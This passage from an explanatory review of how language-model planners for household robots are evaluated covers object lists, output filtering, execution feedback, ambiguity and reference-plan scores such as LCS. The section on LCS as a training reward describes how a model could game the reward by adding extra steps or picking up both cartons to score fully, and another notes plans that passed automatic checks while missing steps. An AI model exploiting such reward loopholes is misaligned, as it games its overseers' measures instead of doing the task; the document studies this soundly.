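*Embodied Task Planning with Large Language Models* (2023) presents TaPA, a planner that works from an instruction and a list of the objects in the room. To make the list, the robot takes pictures from several points in the room, and a detector that isn't limited to a fixed set of categories identifies the objects. TaPA's plans succeeded more often than those of LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. Because the planners themselves differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the object list.

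Chakraborty and colleagues gave the same models an image of the scene, a text description, or both, but compared these only on instructions that included an extra object absent from the scene. Gemma 3 12B wrongly named 36.7 per cent of the absent objects with just an image, 33.0 per cent with just text, and 24.1 per cent with both. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Many errors remained even when the models had both the image and the text.

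A list of objects also doesn't prevent missing steps. Plan B names only objects from the office list, but it leaves out opening the drawer. The list describes the drawer as closed, but the model still has to infer that the drawer must be opened.

### What constrained output can fix

A system can also force the output into the right form, either by limiting the words the model may produce or by discarding bad answers afterwards. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) used the second method on the VirtualHome tasks from *Embodied Agent Interface*. The model writes five answers, a program discards any that are malformed or use an unknown action, and the system uses the most common of the remaining answers.

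Task success in action sequencing rose from 14.4 to 32.6 per cent for OpenPangu-7B and from 32.5 to 35.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. Only OpenPangu's errors have a breakdown:

| Error (OpenPangu-7B) | One answer | Five answers, filtered and put to a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Unparseable text | 8.85% | 0.74% |
| Invented name | 12.46% | 5.93% |
| Missing step | 51.80% | 58.52% |

Formatting errors almost disappeared, but missing steps became more common. Part of the increase probably comes from plans that used to fail in the parser and now fail in the simulator instead. Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most of its plans. If three of five office plans omit "OpenObject Drawer" and are otherwise identical, the vote selects the plan without that step. Xu and colleagues credit the gains to filtering and voting in one passage, and to filtering, voting and new prompts in another,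 so the contribution of each is unclear.

### What feedback can fix

Execution feedback helps a model fix missing steps because it shows which step failed. When Li and colleagues let GPT-4o revise a failed plan up to three times, missing steps fell from 25.3 to 14.1 per cent and task success rose from 65.2 to 77.4 per cent. The rate of invented names stayed at 1.3 per cent. Additional steps rose from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent, perhaps because the model added more actions than the correction required. The feedback was unusually informative because each message included the failed action and the type of error, whereas a real robot might detect only that its hand had hit a closed drawer.

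Feedback also helps with failures that the planner didn't cause. In another BEHAVIOR test, each action had a 10 per cent chance of failing at random, so a plan of average length, 14.6 steps, would have about a 21 per cent chance of running without a failure. GPT-4o succeeded in 15 per cent of tasks without replanning and 55 per cent with it.

The wording of feedback makes a large difference to how often models name invented objects. Chakraborty and colleagues gave three small models either general advice about staying within the scene or a list of the absent objects they had named. With VirtualHome instructions, general advice reduced the share of extra objects that Qwen 14B named from 72.7 to 47.7 per cent, and the explicit list reduced it to 0.3 per cent. In unrelated scenes, the list only reduced the rate from 70.7 to 42.4 per cent. The model often continued to plan with the listed objects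 there because the task couldn't be done without them.

### What a stronger model can fix

In BEHAVIOR, o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, left steps out of 6 per cent of its plans, compared with 25 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 36 per cent for GPT-4o. This is the largest reduction in missing steps in any of these studies, and it came without feedback. o1-preview also made no ordering errors. In VirtualHome, however, it did worse than Mistral Large, mainly because it wrote unparseable text and invented names. Li and colleagues suggest that models that think more may "overthink" short tasks and act on irrelevant objects.

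These models date from 2024, so their exact error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. However, the whole plans written by GPT-4.1, a later model, still contained impossible steps in the tests by Sadhu and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely broke the format of the service-robot commands, but a manual review found that its single-prompt plans often left out required intermediate steps and still passed the automatic checks.

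More reasoning doesn't reliably stop a model from inventing objects. Chakraborty and colleagues ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without its reasoning mode. With reasoning, the rate at which it named extra objects from the instruction fell from 5.2 to 0.2 per cent. But when the researchers removed objects that the task required, the model named 50.9 per cent of them with reasoning and 39.0 per cent without.

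## What happens when the task leaves something unsaid?

A model can write a sensible plan and still get a low score because the task didn't give it enough information. The instruction may be ambiguous, as when it asks for milk and the shop sells several kinds. The object list may omit an object or its state, such as whether a fridge is open. The reference plan may depend on something missing from the prompt, such as how many arms the robot has.

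Choi and colleagues attributed 19 of GPT-3's 162 failed ALFRED tasks to an ambiguous or incorrect instruction and another 21 to missing information about the scene, as when the model tried to take something out of a closed drawer. Together these make up about a quarter of the failures. The count doesn't cover unstated assumptions in reference plans, because Choi and colleagues checked the final state of the room instead of comparing plans.

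### Buying milk

Suppose the task is "Buy a carton of milk" and the visible objects are Fridge, Milk, OatMilk, Basket and Checkout. The allowed actions are the same eight as in the office task, and none of them means "pay". The table shows four possible plans and their LCS scores, with the first plan as the reference.

| Plan | Steps | What the plan assumes | LCS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fridge | Navigation Fridge, OpenObject Fridge, PickupObject Milk, CloseObject Fridge, Navigation Checkout, PutObject Checkout | The milk is behind a closed door | 1 |
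| Open shelf | Navigation Milk, PickupObject Milk, Navigation Checkout, PutObject Checkout | The milk is within reach | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Basket | The first four fridge steps, then Navigation Basket, PutObject Basket, PickupObject Basket, Navigation Checkout, PutObject Checkout | Customers must use a basket | 6/9 = 0.67 |
| Oat milk | The fridge plan with OatMilk instead of Milk | The customer doesn't drink dairy milk | 5/6 = 0.83 |

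The oat milk plan has the highest score of the three alternatives, although it is the most likely to result in the wrong carton. If the open-shelf plan were the reference, the fridge plan would score 0.50 and the other two 0.33. The prompt doesn't indicate which plan the test's makers stored as the reference.

"Milk" most likely means dairy milk, since one object has exactly that name. It is harder to tell how the plan should handle the fridge, because this list doesn't give the fridge's state or the milk's location, whereas the office list marks the drawer as closed. A shopper might see the milk on an open shelf or through a glass door.

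All four plans also assume that one carton is enough and that putting it on the checkout counts as buying it. If buying requires payment, no plan made of these actions can complete the task, and the model should say so. A reference plan that ends with "PutObject Checkout" treats placing the carton there as buying it, but the task doesn't tell the model this.

### What the robot can do

The office reference plan requires the robot to open a drawer while holding the report, which a one-armed robot may be unable to do. In plan A, the robot opens the drawer first, so the plan works with one arm or two. If the task doesn't describe the robot, a planner should therefore prefer plan A, even though it doesn't match the reference.

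Simulators also differ in how many objects the agent can hold. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the limit was one in AI2-THOR and two in VirtualHome. A one-object limit doesn't specify whether the agent can open a drawer while holding something, so the prompt has to state that rule separately.

A reference plan can also depend on facts about the scene that the model doesn't have. Shridhar and colleagues generated ALFRED's demonstrations with a planning program that used information unavailable to the agent being tested. If a fork starts inside a drawer, for example, the program can go straight there, while the agent has to search or guess.

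### Commands that don't match their reference plans

ALFRED's instructions are also sometimes wrong, because people wrote them after watching the demonstrations and made mistakes in describing them. *Revisiting ALFRED* (Jang, 2025) used o1-preview to compare the instructions in two of ALFRED's test sets with the reference sequences.

| Error | Example | Rooms seen in training (820 commands) | New rooms (821 commands) |
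|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The command is to microwave a potato, but the reference uses an egg | 176 | 112 |
| Wrong or unclear place | The command is to put toilet paper on the tank lid, but the reference puts it in the toilet | 160 | 146 |
| Mismatched steps | The command is to put a plate in the fridge, but the reference washes it first | 128 | 136 |

Assuming one label per command, as the prompt's format implies, o1-preview flagged 57 per cent of the commands in the first set and 48 per cent in the second. Not all of the flagged commands were wrong. Under the prompt, the model had to treat the reference sequence as the truth and look for problems only in the command. One example in the prompt marks "on the counter left of the sink" as an error because the reference has only "countertop". That command may be accurate and the reference notation too coarse to show it.

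Jang then had o1-preview write a new command from each task type and reference sequence, and people checked and corrected the results. This produced 506 commands, one for each demonstration. For EB-ALFRED, Yang and colleagues had also improved some of ALFRED's instructions because they were low quality.

Jang gives no success rate for the original commands, so we don't know how much the new commands improved success. GPT-4o completed 75.2 per cent of the tasks with the new commands, but the difference from GPT-4's earlier 40.38 per cent could also come from the change in model and prompt.

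Jang reports that the causes of failure changed. Mismatched commands accounted for 27 per cent of failures with the original commands and none with the new ones. The share of execution failures rose from 49 to 66 per cent and that of planning failures from 24 to 34 per cent. Removing the mismatches and rescaling the rest to 100 per cent would produce almost exactly the same increases, so they are not evidence that the models became worse at planning.

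The new commands are also easier to match than a real user's would be, because o1-preview was given the answer when it wrote them. Jang tested a less direct style by putting some of the information in a separate sentence. For example, the first sentence explains that the household keeps cloths in the bathtub basin, and the second asks the robot to put the cloth in "the usual spot". The table shows task success when the model wrote the whole plan in advance.

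| Model | Direct command | Indirect command with context | Indirect command alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 58.7% | 19.2% |
| o1-preview | 69.7% | 57.8% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (half the tasks) | 61.4% | 58.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.7% | 39.4% | 11.9% |

Without the context, the model can only guess where the usual spot is, so the last column measures how often its guess matches the stored goal. A planner that asked would have been more likely to put the cloth in the right place.

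### A mug that may already be clean

Sometimes the agent can find the missing information by looking. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this and change their plans accordingly. The benchmark has 108 tasks of 12 types in simulated kitchens, living rooms and bathrooms. The same instruction can require different steps depending on the scene. For example, an agent told to put away a mug can put it straight into the cabinet if it is clean. If the mug is dirty, the agent has to put it in the sink, fetch a sponge, turn on the tap, clean the mug and turn the tap off. If there is food in the sink, the agent must remove that first because it blocks the tap.

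The prompt lists the objects in the scene but not their states. At each turn, the model writes a complete plan, but the simulator carries out only the first step. The model then receives images from before and after that step and a message indicating only whether it succeeded. The simulator handles navigation and grasping. A task is complete when the scene meets its goals, such as a clean mug in the cabinet. Kitchens must also be left in order, with the fridge closed and the tap off.

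The table compares this set-up with a version without images. Both include the success messages. The scores are medians over repeated runs, except for GPT-5.2's, which comes from a single run.

| Model | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.3% | 25.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 68.8% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 32.4% | 13.9% |
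| GPT-4o | 23.4% | 4.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 5.8% | 6.7% |

Images made almost no difference to GPT-4o on EB-ALFRED's high-level tasks, where detailed error messages helped it recover, but here they made a large difference to all but the weakest models. Text can replace some of the information in the images. Kimi-K2.5's score without images rose from 21.9 to 41.4 per cent when it was told why a step had failed, for example that the mug must be in the sink before cleaning. Without images or any feedback, its score fell to 14.2 per cent, and GPT-4o completed no tasks.

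The condition without images or feedback is closest to static planning, because the model receives no new information after it starts. No fixed list of steps suits both a clean and a dirty mug, so a text-only test has to include the mug's state in the object list or accept a plan with a conditional step.

When models are given images, their scores depend on vision as well as planning. For example, GPT-4o mistook a reflection on a pan for flames. Microsoft's *AsgardBench* announcement also lists looping through the same actions and losing track of progress among the common failures.

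Tupini and colleagues spell out many rules that other tests leave unstated. Under the rules in their prompt, the agent can hold only one item, and a container must be clean before anything goes into it. No rule covers whether the agent can open a cabinet with its hand full, but in a sample plan in the prompt, the agent opens the cabinet before picking up the mug, as in plan A.

### When to ask, assume or decline

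If a customer asks for milk without saying which kind, a robot can't find out by looking. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for deciding when to ask. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the system keeps the options that score above a threshold. If only one option remains, the robot carries it out, but if several remain, it asks a person to choose.

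The threshold comes from a set of N example tasks with known answers. For each example, the system calculates 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, which is large when the model was confidently wrong. Let ε be the error rate that the user will accept, and let q be the value that a share ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉/N of these numbers do not exceed. For a new task, the system keeps the set

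C = {y : f(y) ≥ 1 − q},

where f(y) is the model's probability for option y. If new tasks resemble the examples, the set contains the correct option at least 1 − ε of the time.

In the milk task, suppose the model gives PickupObject Milk a probability of 0.65 and PickupObject OatMilk 0.25. If q is 0.8, the threshold is 0.2, so both options remain and the robot asks which one to pick up. If q is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, so only Milk remains and the robot picks it up without asking.

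Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen, with instructions that were often ambiguous, such as to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there was a plastic bowl and a metal one. Without help, 62 per cent of the plans were correct. KnowNo raised this to 87 per cent, with help in 67 per cent of cases. A simpler method without KnowNo's calibrated threshold needed help in 81 per cent of cases to reach the same accuracy.

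KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the text describes all the relevant objects and that the person answers correctly. KnowNo can therefore help with the choice of milk, but the guarantee doesn't cover a missing fact about the fridge.

A robot can also ask too many questions. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with an ambiguous and a clear version, and sorts the ambiguous ones by what the robot needs to know. If the answer depends on a person's preference, such as which mug to use, the robot should ask. If common sense is enough, as with washing vegetables for a salad, it should usually act without asking. Questions about safety are more acceptable, even when the answer seems obvious.

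KnowNo and the other methods Ivanova and colleagues tested mostly either always asked for clarification or never did. With GPT-4, the best method kept more options for the ambiguous version of a task than for the clear one in only 20 per cent of pairs. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that KnowNo did better in its original tests because those tasks were simpler and more uniform. The models are old, but the result shows that asking often is not evidence that a planner recognises ambiguity.

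A planner can also compare the instruction with the robot's abilities. *CIRRA* (2026) describes a system for household robots that checks whether each requested action corresponds to exactly one of the robot's skills and whether the location is clear. If not, the robot asks a question and offers a few possible interpretations. "Buy" would fail this check in the milk task because none of the eight actions includes paying. The robot could offer to take the milk to the checkout for somebody else to pay, or decline if nobody can.

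When a choice is minor and easy to reverse, stating an assumption may be better than asking. If the robot says "I'll get dairy milk unless you want oat," the customer can object and otherwise doesn't need to answer. But the robot shouldn't treat silence as consent if the wrong choice could damage something, as with the metal bowl.

### Whether models recognise missing information

Models often fail to ask or decline when they should. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected 500 questions that people might put to a household robot and found that 32.4 per cent lacked necessary information. They also tested models on 1,636 questions that the robot should decline to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, declined 42.79 per cent of them, compared with 91.17 per cent for people. When several objects fitted the description, as with "the white cabinet"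 in a room with more than one, no model declined more than 10.62 per cent. An instruction to fetch "milk" from a shelf with several kinds is most like this case. The questions were about recorded or simulated scenes, so the results don't show directly how often a planner would stop before acting.

Newer models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports on 100 sessions of simulated company work per model, with details missing from the tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 asked, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions, when a shopping robot might already be at the checkout. Instructions may affect how often models ask. *LHAW* (2026), which also removes details from workplace tasks, explicitly tells agents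 to ask for missing information.

The kind of information that is missing also matters. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave software agents 48 tasks with the goal, the context or the rules made vague or left out. An unclear goal reduced the completion rate by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear rules reduced it by only 2.1 points, but the share of runs that followed all the rules fell by 73.0 points. The grader checked rules that the agents had never received, so part of this drop has the same cause as the one-armed robot's failure in the office.

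Huang and colleagues estimate that answering agents' questions would help them finish incomplete tasks but would not prevent most rule violations. An agent has little reason to ask about a rule if nothing suggests that it exists. Test makers therefore can't rely on agents' questions to fill every gap in a prompt.

### Why a question scores zero

In the milk task, a model that replies only "Dairy or oat?" scores 0 on exact match and LCS, because the reply contains none of the reference steps. The oat milk plan scores 0.83 on LCS. Exact match also rewards guessing. If a model's guess has probability p of matching the reference plan, its expected score is p, while asking scores 0. So guessing has the higher expected score even when p is 0.1 and the wrong choice would have serious consequences.

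Stating an assumption doesn't improve a plan's score. If the model writes "I assume you want dairy milk" above a plan that matches the reference exactly, a strict parser counts the line as an extra step, which lowers the score, and a lenient one deletes it, so the warning earns no credit.

Some tests do let the agent ask questions. *ZeroHero* (2026), which trains small language agents for a text-based household, includes "ask" among the allowed actions but limits the number of questions. Requests may leave out the destination, how to treat an object or how many objects are needed. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a smart-home benchmark, uses a language model to judge the questions. A good question is about missing information, such as which device to control. Questions that repeat known facts fail, as do general ones like "What do you want to do?"

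Whether asking a question helps a planner depends on the answer it gets. *OntoPlan* (2026) compares a fixed automatic reply with real answers from a user. Told to put coffee cups back where they came from, the planner asked where that was. It failed with the automatic reply but succeeded when the user told it that the cups belonged in a kitchen on another floor. Huang and colleagues' agents received no reply, so a run could count as incomplete even when asking was the right step. The office test has no way to answer questions either.

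## Does a mismatch with the reference mean the plan is wrong?

A mismatch doesn't prove that a plan is wrong, even when the prompt includes everything the model needs. Plan A, the office plan that opens the drawer first, works despite its mismatch. An exact match does show that the model's plan works, provided the reference plan works. To find out how often mismatched plans fail, researchers need both a reference score and an independent judgement of the same plans, but few studies have collected both.

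### Low scores for plans that people accept

The best-known comparison comes from *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. Huang and colleagues randomly selected 88 test tasks, including "Get glass of milk" and "Wash dirty dishes", from the 292 household tasks in VirtualHome's collection of human-written plans. They gave the model each task's name and one solved example, but no list of objects.

They measured each planner's executability, averaged over seven simulated homes. They also measured its LCS score against a human-written plan, using the closest one if there were several. To measure correctness, they asked ten people to judge, yes or no, whether each plan's steps could complete the task. The raters saw the plans in random order and didn't know which system had written each one. The raters also judged the human-written plans.

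| Planner | Executability | LCS score | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (175B), free text | 7.79% | 17.82% | 77.86% |
| GPT-3 (175B), steps mapped to allowed actions | 73.05% | 24.09% | 66.13% |
| Codex (12B), free text | 18.07% | 16.97% | 64.87% |
| Codex (12B), steps mapped to allowed actions | 78.57% | 24.72% | 54.88% |
| GPT-3 (13B), trained on VirtualHome plans | 66.07% | 34.08% | 64.92% |
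| People | 100% | – | 70.05% |

Codex is an OpenAI model for writing code. The mapped versions also used the solved example most similar to the task.

For both models, mapping raised the LCS score and lowered the correctness rating. The LCS score rose because the mapped steps used the same vocabulary as the human-written plans. Huang and colleagues found that correctness fell mainly because the mapping handled compound steps badly and some plans ended too early. No single allowed action covers a compound step such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste". Plans ended early partly because VirtualHome lacks actions that the tasks need.

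These results could mean that GPT-3's free-text plans were mostly right and the LCS score failed to show it, or that the raters were too lenient. Huang and colleagues noticed that smaller models often left out obvious steps or just reworded the task, such as answering "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed". Raters sometimes accepted these plans, perhaps because they filled in the missing steps themselves. The questionnaire also encouraged leniency, because raters had to judge whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario" and to use their first intuition. Plan B never opens the drawer, but it could pass under these instructions because the drawer might already be open.

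Both readings are partly right, because a plan that a person can follow may still be useless to a robot. The simulator could run fewer than 8 per cent of GPT-3's free-text plans. Mapping raised executability by 65 percentage points, a large improvement for any agent that had to carry out the plans, but it raised the LCS score by only 6 points. The LCS score also rose even though people judged the mapped plans less likely to achieve the goal.

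The size of the fall in correctness is uncertain. The standard errors across the ten raters were 6.42 points for the free-text plans and 8.38 for the mapped ones. If the two sets of ratings were independent, the fall of 11.7 points would be about 1.1 standard errors. The fall is probably real, because Codex's rating fell by a similar amount and the same raters probably judged both sets, which would make the comparison more precise. GPT-3's lead of 7.8 points over people is weaker evidence and doesn't establish that GPT-3 planned better.

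The LCS score was a better guide to correctness when all the planners wrote in the same format. Huang and colleagues tested seven models with free text, from a small GPT-2 (LCS score 3.19 per cent, correctness 15.81 per cent) to the largest GPT-3, and the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.79. But the smaller GPT-3 that they trained on VirtualHome plans had learned to write the way the annotators did, and its LCS score was almost twice that of the largest GPT-3's free text, even though raters accepted fewer of its plans.

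### How closely human plans agree

When Huang and colleagues compared different people's plans for the same task, the highest LCS score they found was 48.9 per cent, so a model's score of 24 per cent is less poor than it looks next to a maximum of 100. Because most of the tasks had only one human-written plan, a model's score depended heavily on who wrote it.

The researchers behind *VirtualHome* had already measured the average agreement between pairs of plans for four activities:

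| Activity | Human-written plans | Average LCS score between pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Watch TV | 128 | 0.40 |
| Make coffee | 69 | 0.26 |
| Fold laundry | 11 | 0.08 |
| Clean | 42 | 0.04 |

GPT-3's 0.24 after mapping is therefore close to the agreement between two people's plans for making coffee.

A model can exceed 0.489 by learning one annotator's habits, so the figure is not a strict limit. It also applies to tasks with very short names. "Clean" doesn't specify what to clean, and people's plans for that task unsurprisingly had almost nothing in common. When Huang and colleagues added a description of how to do each task, the LCS score of GPT-3's mapped plans rose from 24.09 to 31.05 per cent, while executability barely changed, from 73.05 to 74.15 per cent. The description mainly specified which of several workable methods to use. The office task has only six objects and eight actions,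 so two people's plans for it would probably agree more closely.

The reference plans were also often incomplete. The raters accepted only 70.05 per cent of the human-written plans, so they would also reject about 30 per cent of the output of a planner that copied those plans exactly. In an earlier check of 100 plans in the collection, with five raters per plan, *VirtualHome* found that 64 per cent were complete, 28 per cent lacked minor steps and 8 per cent lacked crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The annotators had to build their plans from a fixed set of blocks, which limited what they could express.

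In one of the human-written plans for "Brush teeth", the person goes to the bathroom, picks up the toothpaste and then picks up the toothbrush. GPT-3's free-text plan includes turning on the water, putting toothpaste on the brush and brushing. Only two of its seven steps, going to the bathroom and grabbing the toothbrush, match the human plan, so its LCS score would be 2/7, or about 0.29. A plan identical to the human one would score 1, even though it doesn't include brushing.

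### Habits in the reference plans

A planner can also raise its score by learning how the reference plans are usually written. When Song and colleagues replaced the nine similar examples in LLM-Planner's prompt with nine random ones from the same set of 100, exact match fell from 40.59 to 17.48 per cent. They tested this on the same 100 examples, leaving each one out of the prompt when it was being tested.

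The random examples still included the format and the action names, so the drop must come from losing examples of closely related tasks. If ALFRED's seven task types were equally common among the 100 examples, about a quarter of the random prompts would contain no example of the same type as the task being planned.

A similar example can show the model conventions, such as that the simulator calls the recycle bin "GarbageCan" or that the reference plan closes the fridge after taking something out. It can also provide knowledge of the task, such as that a microwave must be shut before it can heat a potato. Exact match doesn't distinguish between missing a convention and getting the task wrong. A plan that leaves the fridge open after fetching the potato gets the same zero as a plan that never heats the potato.

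Task success gives some indication of how much useful knowledge the planner gets from similar examples, because it doesn't depend on the reference's wording. When Song and colleagues let the retrieval program choose from 50 solved examples, the agent's success rate in new rooms was 10.06 per cent. It rose to 15.36 per cent with 100 examples and 17.80 per cent with the full training set of about 21,000. A larger set is likely to contain closer matches, and these helped the agent finish more tasks. Choi and colleagues scored completed subgoals and also found that similar examples helped. The benefit therefore can't come only from matching the reference's style, though it may come partly from learning naming conventions, since the controller also needs the simulator's names for objects.

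Huang and colleagues ran a similar test, replacing the most similar example with a fixed one. GPT-3's LCS score fell only from 24.09 to 22.92 per cent, but its executability fell from 73.05 to 60.82 per cent. Codex's executability fell from 78.57 to 50.86 per cent. In this test, similar examples mainly helped the models write plans that the simulator could run. What a simulator can run can also be a local convention. Asked to order pizza, a model might search for a pizza shop and click through to the checkout, which would be sensible on a real computer, but the closest human plan in VirtualHome might be to walk to a computer, switch it on and type on the keyboard.

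A model can also copy a pattern from an example when it doesn't suit the new task. In one of the fixed examples, the plan for reading a book was to walk to the home office, fetch a novel, find a chair, sit down and read. GPT-3's free-text plan for vacuuming follows the same pattern: walk to the home office, fetch the vacuum, find a chair, sit down and vacuum.

These results suggest that both convention and knowledge contributed to LLM-Planner's loss of 23 percentage points, but they don't show how much each contributed. Song and colleagues report only exact match for the version with random examples. Comparing the task success of the two versions with the same controller would give a better estimate.

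### Ranking models and judging single plans

In household tasks with much longer plans, a reference score ranked four models in the same order as human raters did but suggested very different success rates. *ActPlan-1K* (Su, Ling and colleagues, 2024) gave models a written task and images of a simulated home. The benchmark has 1,187 instances of 153 activities, and people wrote the reference plans. Normal activities average about 24 steps, while those with an added complication average about 32. For example, one activity is to pack gift baskets with cookies, cheese and other items, and in the altered version two of the cookies are burnt and should be left out.

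Human raters marked a plan as correct if it would achieve the goal, even if its steps were in a different order from the reference. The LCS score counted two steps as matching if a language model's numerical representations of them were similar enough, so the wording didn't have to be identical.

| Model | Judged correct | LCS score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.7% | 0.38 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 18.4% | 0.48 |
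| GPT-4V | 22.3% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1% | 0.67 |

Raters accepted fewer than a third of Gemini's plans, even though its LCS score was 0.67. One missing step can make a long plan fail while hardly affecting its score. If a plan omits one essential step from a 24-step reference and is otherwise identical, its LCS score is 23/24, or about 0.96. Missing actions were the most common error in the plans that Su and colleagues examined in detail.

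Four models are too few to show how reliable the ranking is. Su and colleagues also don't report how well the LCS score separates correct from incorrect plans by the same model, which a grader would need to know to judge a single plan.

They also tested a more elaborate grader on single plans, training BLEURT, a model for scoring text, to predict the human verdict from the plan and the reference. On test activities, the larger version of BLEURT matched the human verdict on 80.2 per cent of Gemini's plans and 76.5 per cent of GPT-4V's. But raters had rejected about 78 per cent of GPT-4V's plans across the benchmark, so a grader that rejected every one would have done about as well. On a correlation measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, BLEURT reached only 0.321 for Gemini and 0.367 for GPT-4V on the validation activities.

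Tests of newer models on formal planning problems show a similar pattern. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* compares each action in a plan with the closest of five reference plans. Its five sets of problems rank in the same order by average match score as by share of valid plans. But in the set about scheduling satellite observations, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest match score, 0.46, and produced no valid plans, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.33 and 39 per cent of its plans were valid. Match scores can therefore show which set of problems is harder but still be misleading about which model plans better within a set.

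### LCS as a training reward

The choice of score matters more when researchers use the score to train a planner, because the model then learns whatever raises it. *RoboGPT-R1* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, in two stages. The model first learned to imitate plans written by Gemini 2.0 Flash. It then wrote several plans for each task, and a program scored each one. Training made the plans that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

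The reward was

R = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × k/n,

where k is the length of the longest common subsequence and n is the length of the reference plan. The format score checks that the output has the required parts and uses valid actions. Liu and colleagues chose the LCS because it takes order into account and still gives credit for correct steps after an early mistake.

They compared it with two other rewards in the second stage. One counted steps that matched the reference in the same position. The other, from an earlier planner called REBP, measured progress from the start of the plan. The table shows task success on EB-ALFRED.

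| Reward in the second stage | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No second stage | 42.00% | 26% |
| Same step in same position | 43.67% | 20% |
| REBP | 48.33% | 34% |
| LCS | 55.33% | 50% |

This is some of the best evidence for reference plans. The simulator measured success by what the agent achieved, so the model hadn't just learned to imitate the reference's wording. In the same tests, GPT-4o scored 51.67 per cent and GPT-4.1 scored 64.67 per cent.

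The gains were much smaller in an environment the model wasn't trained on. The training data came from ALFRED and EB-ALFRED tasks. On EB-Habitat, the final model scored 22.00 per cent, compared with 14.67 per cent for the untrained one. Much of what it learned seems to have been specific to ALFRED.

The formula could also train a model to write unnecessary steps. Liu and colleagues warn that simple matching lets a model get a higher reward by generating more actions, but k/n has the same weakness, because adding a step can never reduce k and n is fixed. If a model writes the full office reference plan and then adds "OpenObject Drawer, PickupObject Report", the report ends up back in the robot's hand, but k/n is still 6/6 = 1. A model could also get a full score without identifying which milk the reference uses, by picking up both cartons, even if the robot can hold only one. The large gain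 in task success suggests that this didn't become a serious problem in Liu and colleagues' training run.

Dividing by the length of the longer plan, as the usual LCS score does, discourages extra steps but can score a failing plan above a working one. With k/n, plan A, which works, and plan B, which fails, both get 5/6, so training would not favor either. With the longer length, A gets 0.71 and B gets 0.83, so training on those two plans would make B more likely. *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (2025) also divides by the longer plan's length and adds a length penalty, but it pairs steps by meaning instead of using the LCS.

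Rewarding a model for matching the reference can make its plans less executable. In 2018, *VirtualHome* used the LCS score as a reward for a small neural network that turned descriptions into plans. The network's LCS score rose from 0.686 to 0.732, but the share of plans that the simulator could run fell from 38.6 to 35.5 per cent. *VirtualHome* attributes this fall to length, because the network wrote shorter plans before this training and shorter plans are more likely to run. When a small reward for executability was added, the LCS score rose to 0.740 and the executable share to 39.8 per cent.

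Another option is to compare a plan with the reference only when the plan is invalid. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), any valid plan earns a reward of 1, and an invalid plan earns the length of its longest unbroken match with the reference, divided by the reference's length. Plan A would earn 1 and plan B would earn 3/6 = 0.5. This removes the penalty for valid plans that differ from the reference, but it requires a program that checks whether a plan is valid.

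### The case for reference scoring

Reference scoring doesn't need a simulator, so it also works for offices and shops that have none. Once someone has written the reference plan, a computer can score thousands of answers at almost no cost, and the same answer always gets the same score. Human judgements are slower and vary more, as the standard errors in Huang and colleagues' ratings show. Reference scoring also keeps control failures out of the planning score, which is why Korchemnyi and colleagues prefer it.

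Testing whether a plan works still takes more effort than comparing it with a reference sequence, but the difference is smaller than it used to be. In *Plan Right, Then Plan Tight*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a planner with a rule-based checker that tests a plan in milliseconds without a full simulator. But the checker needs a formal description of the starting scene, the goal and the effects of each action, which is harder to prepare than a single reference sequence.

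*VirtualHome* also gives some evidence that the LCS score agrees with human judgement. Five people watched a simulated character carry out ten generated plans from each of four score ranges (0.5 to 0.65, 0.65 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.95, and 0.95 to 1) and judged how well each plan matched the description. Plans with higher LCS scores generally got higher human ratings, though some with near-perfect scores got poor ratings, possibly because of faults in the animation.

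Huang and colleagues cite this result as support for using LCS when human ratings are impractical. But the study had only 40 plans, all of which had to run in the simulator for people to watch them, and none scored below 0.5. The models that Huang and colleagues tested all averaged below 0.35. The 2018 result supports using LCS to tell a near-copy of the reference from a partial match, at least among plans that run, but it doesn't justify treating a score of 0.2 as evidence that a plan fails.

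## What can be used instead of a single reference?

A fair grader should pass both the six-step office reference and plan A, which opens the drawer first, and should fail plan B, which never opens it. Several methods can do this, but they all need more preparation than storing one action sequence, and each makes different mistakes.

### Several references

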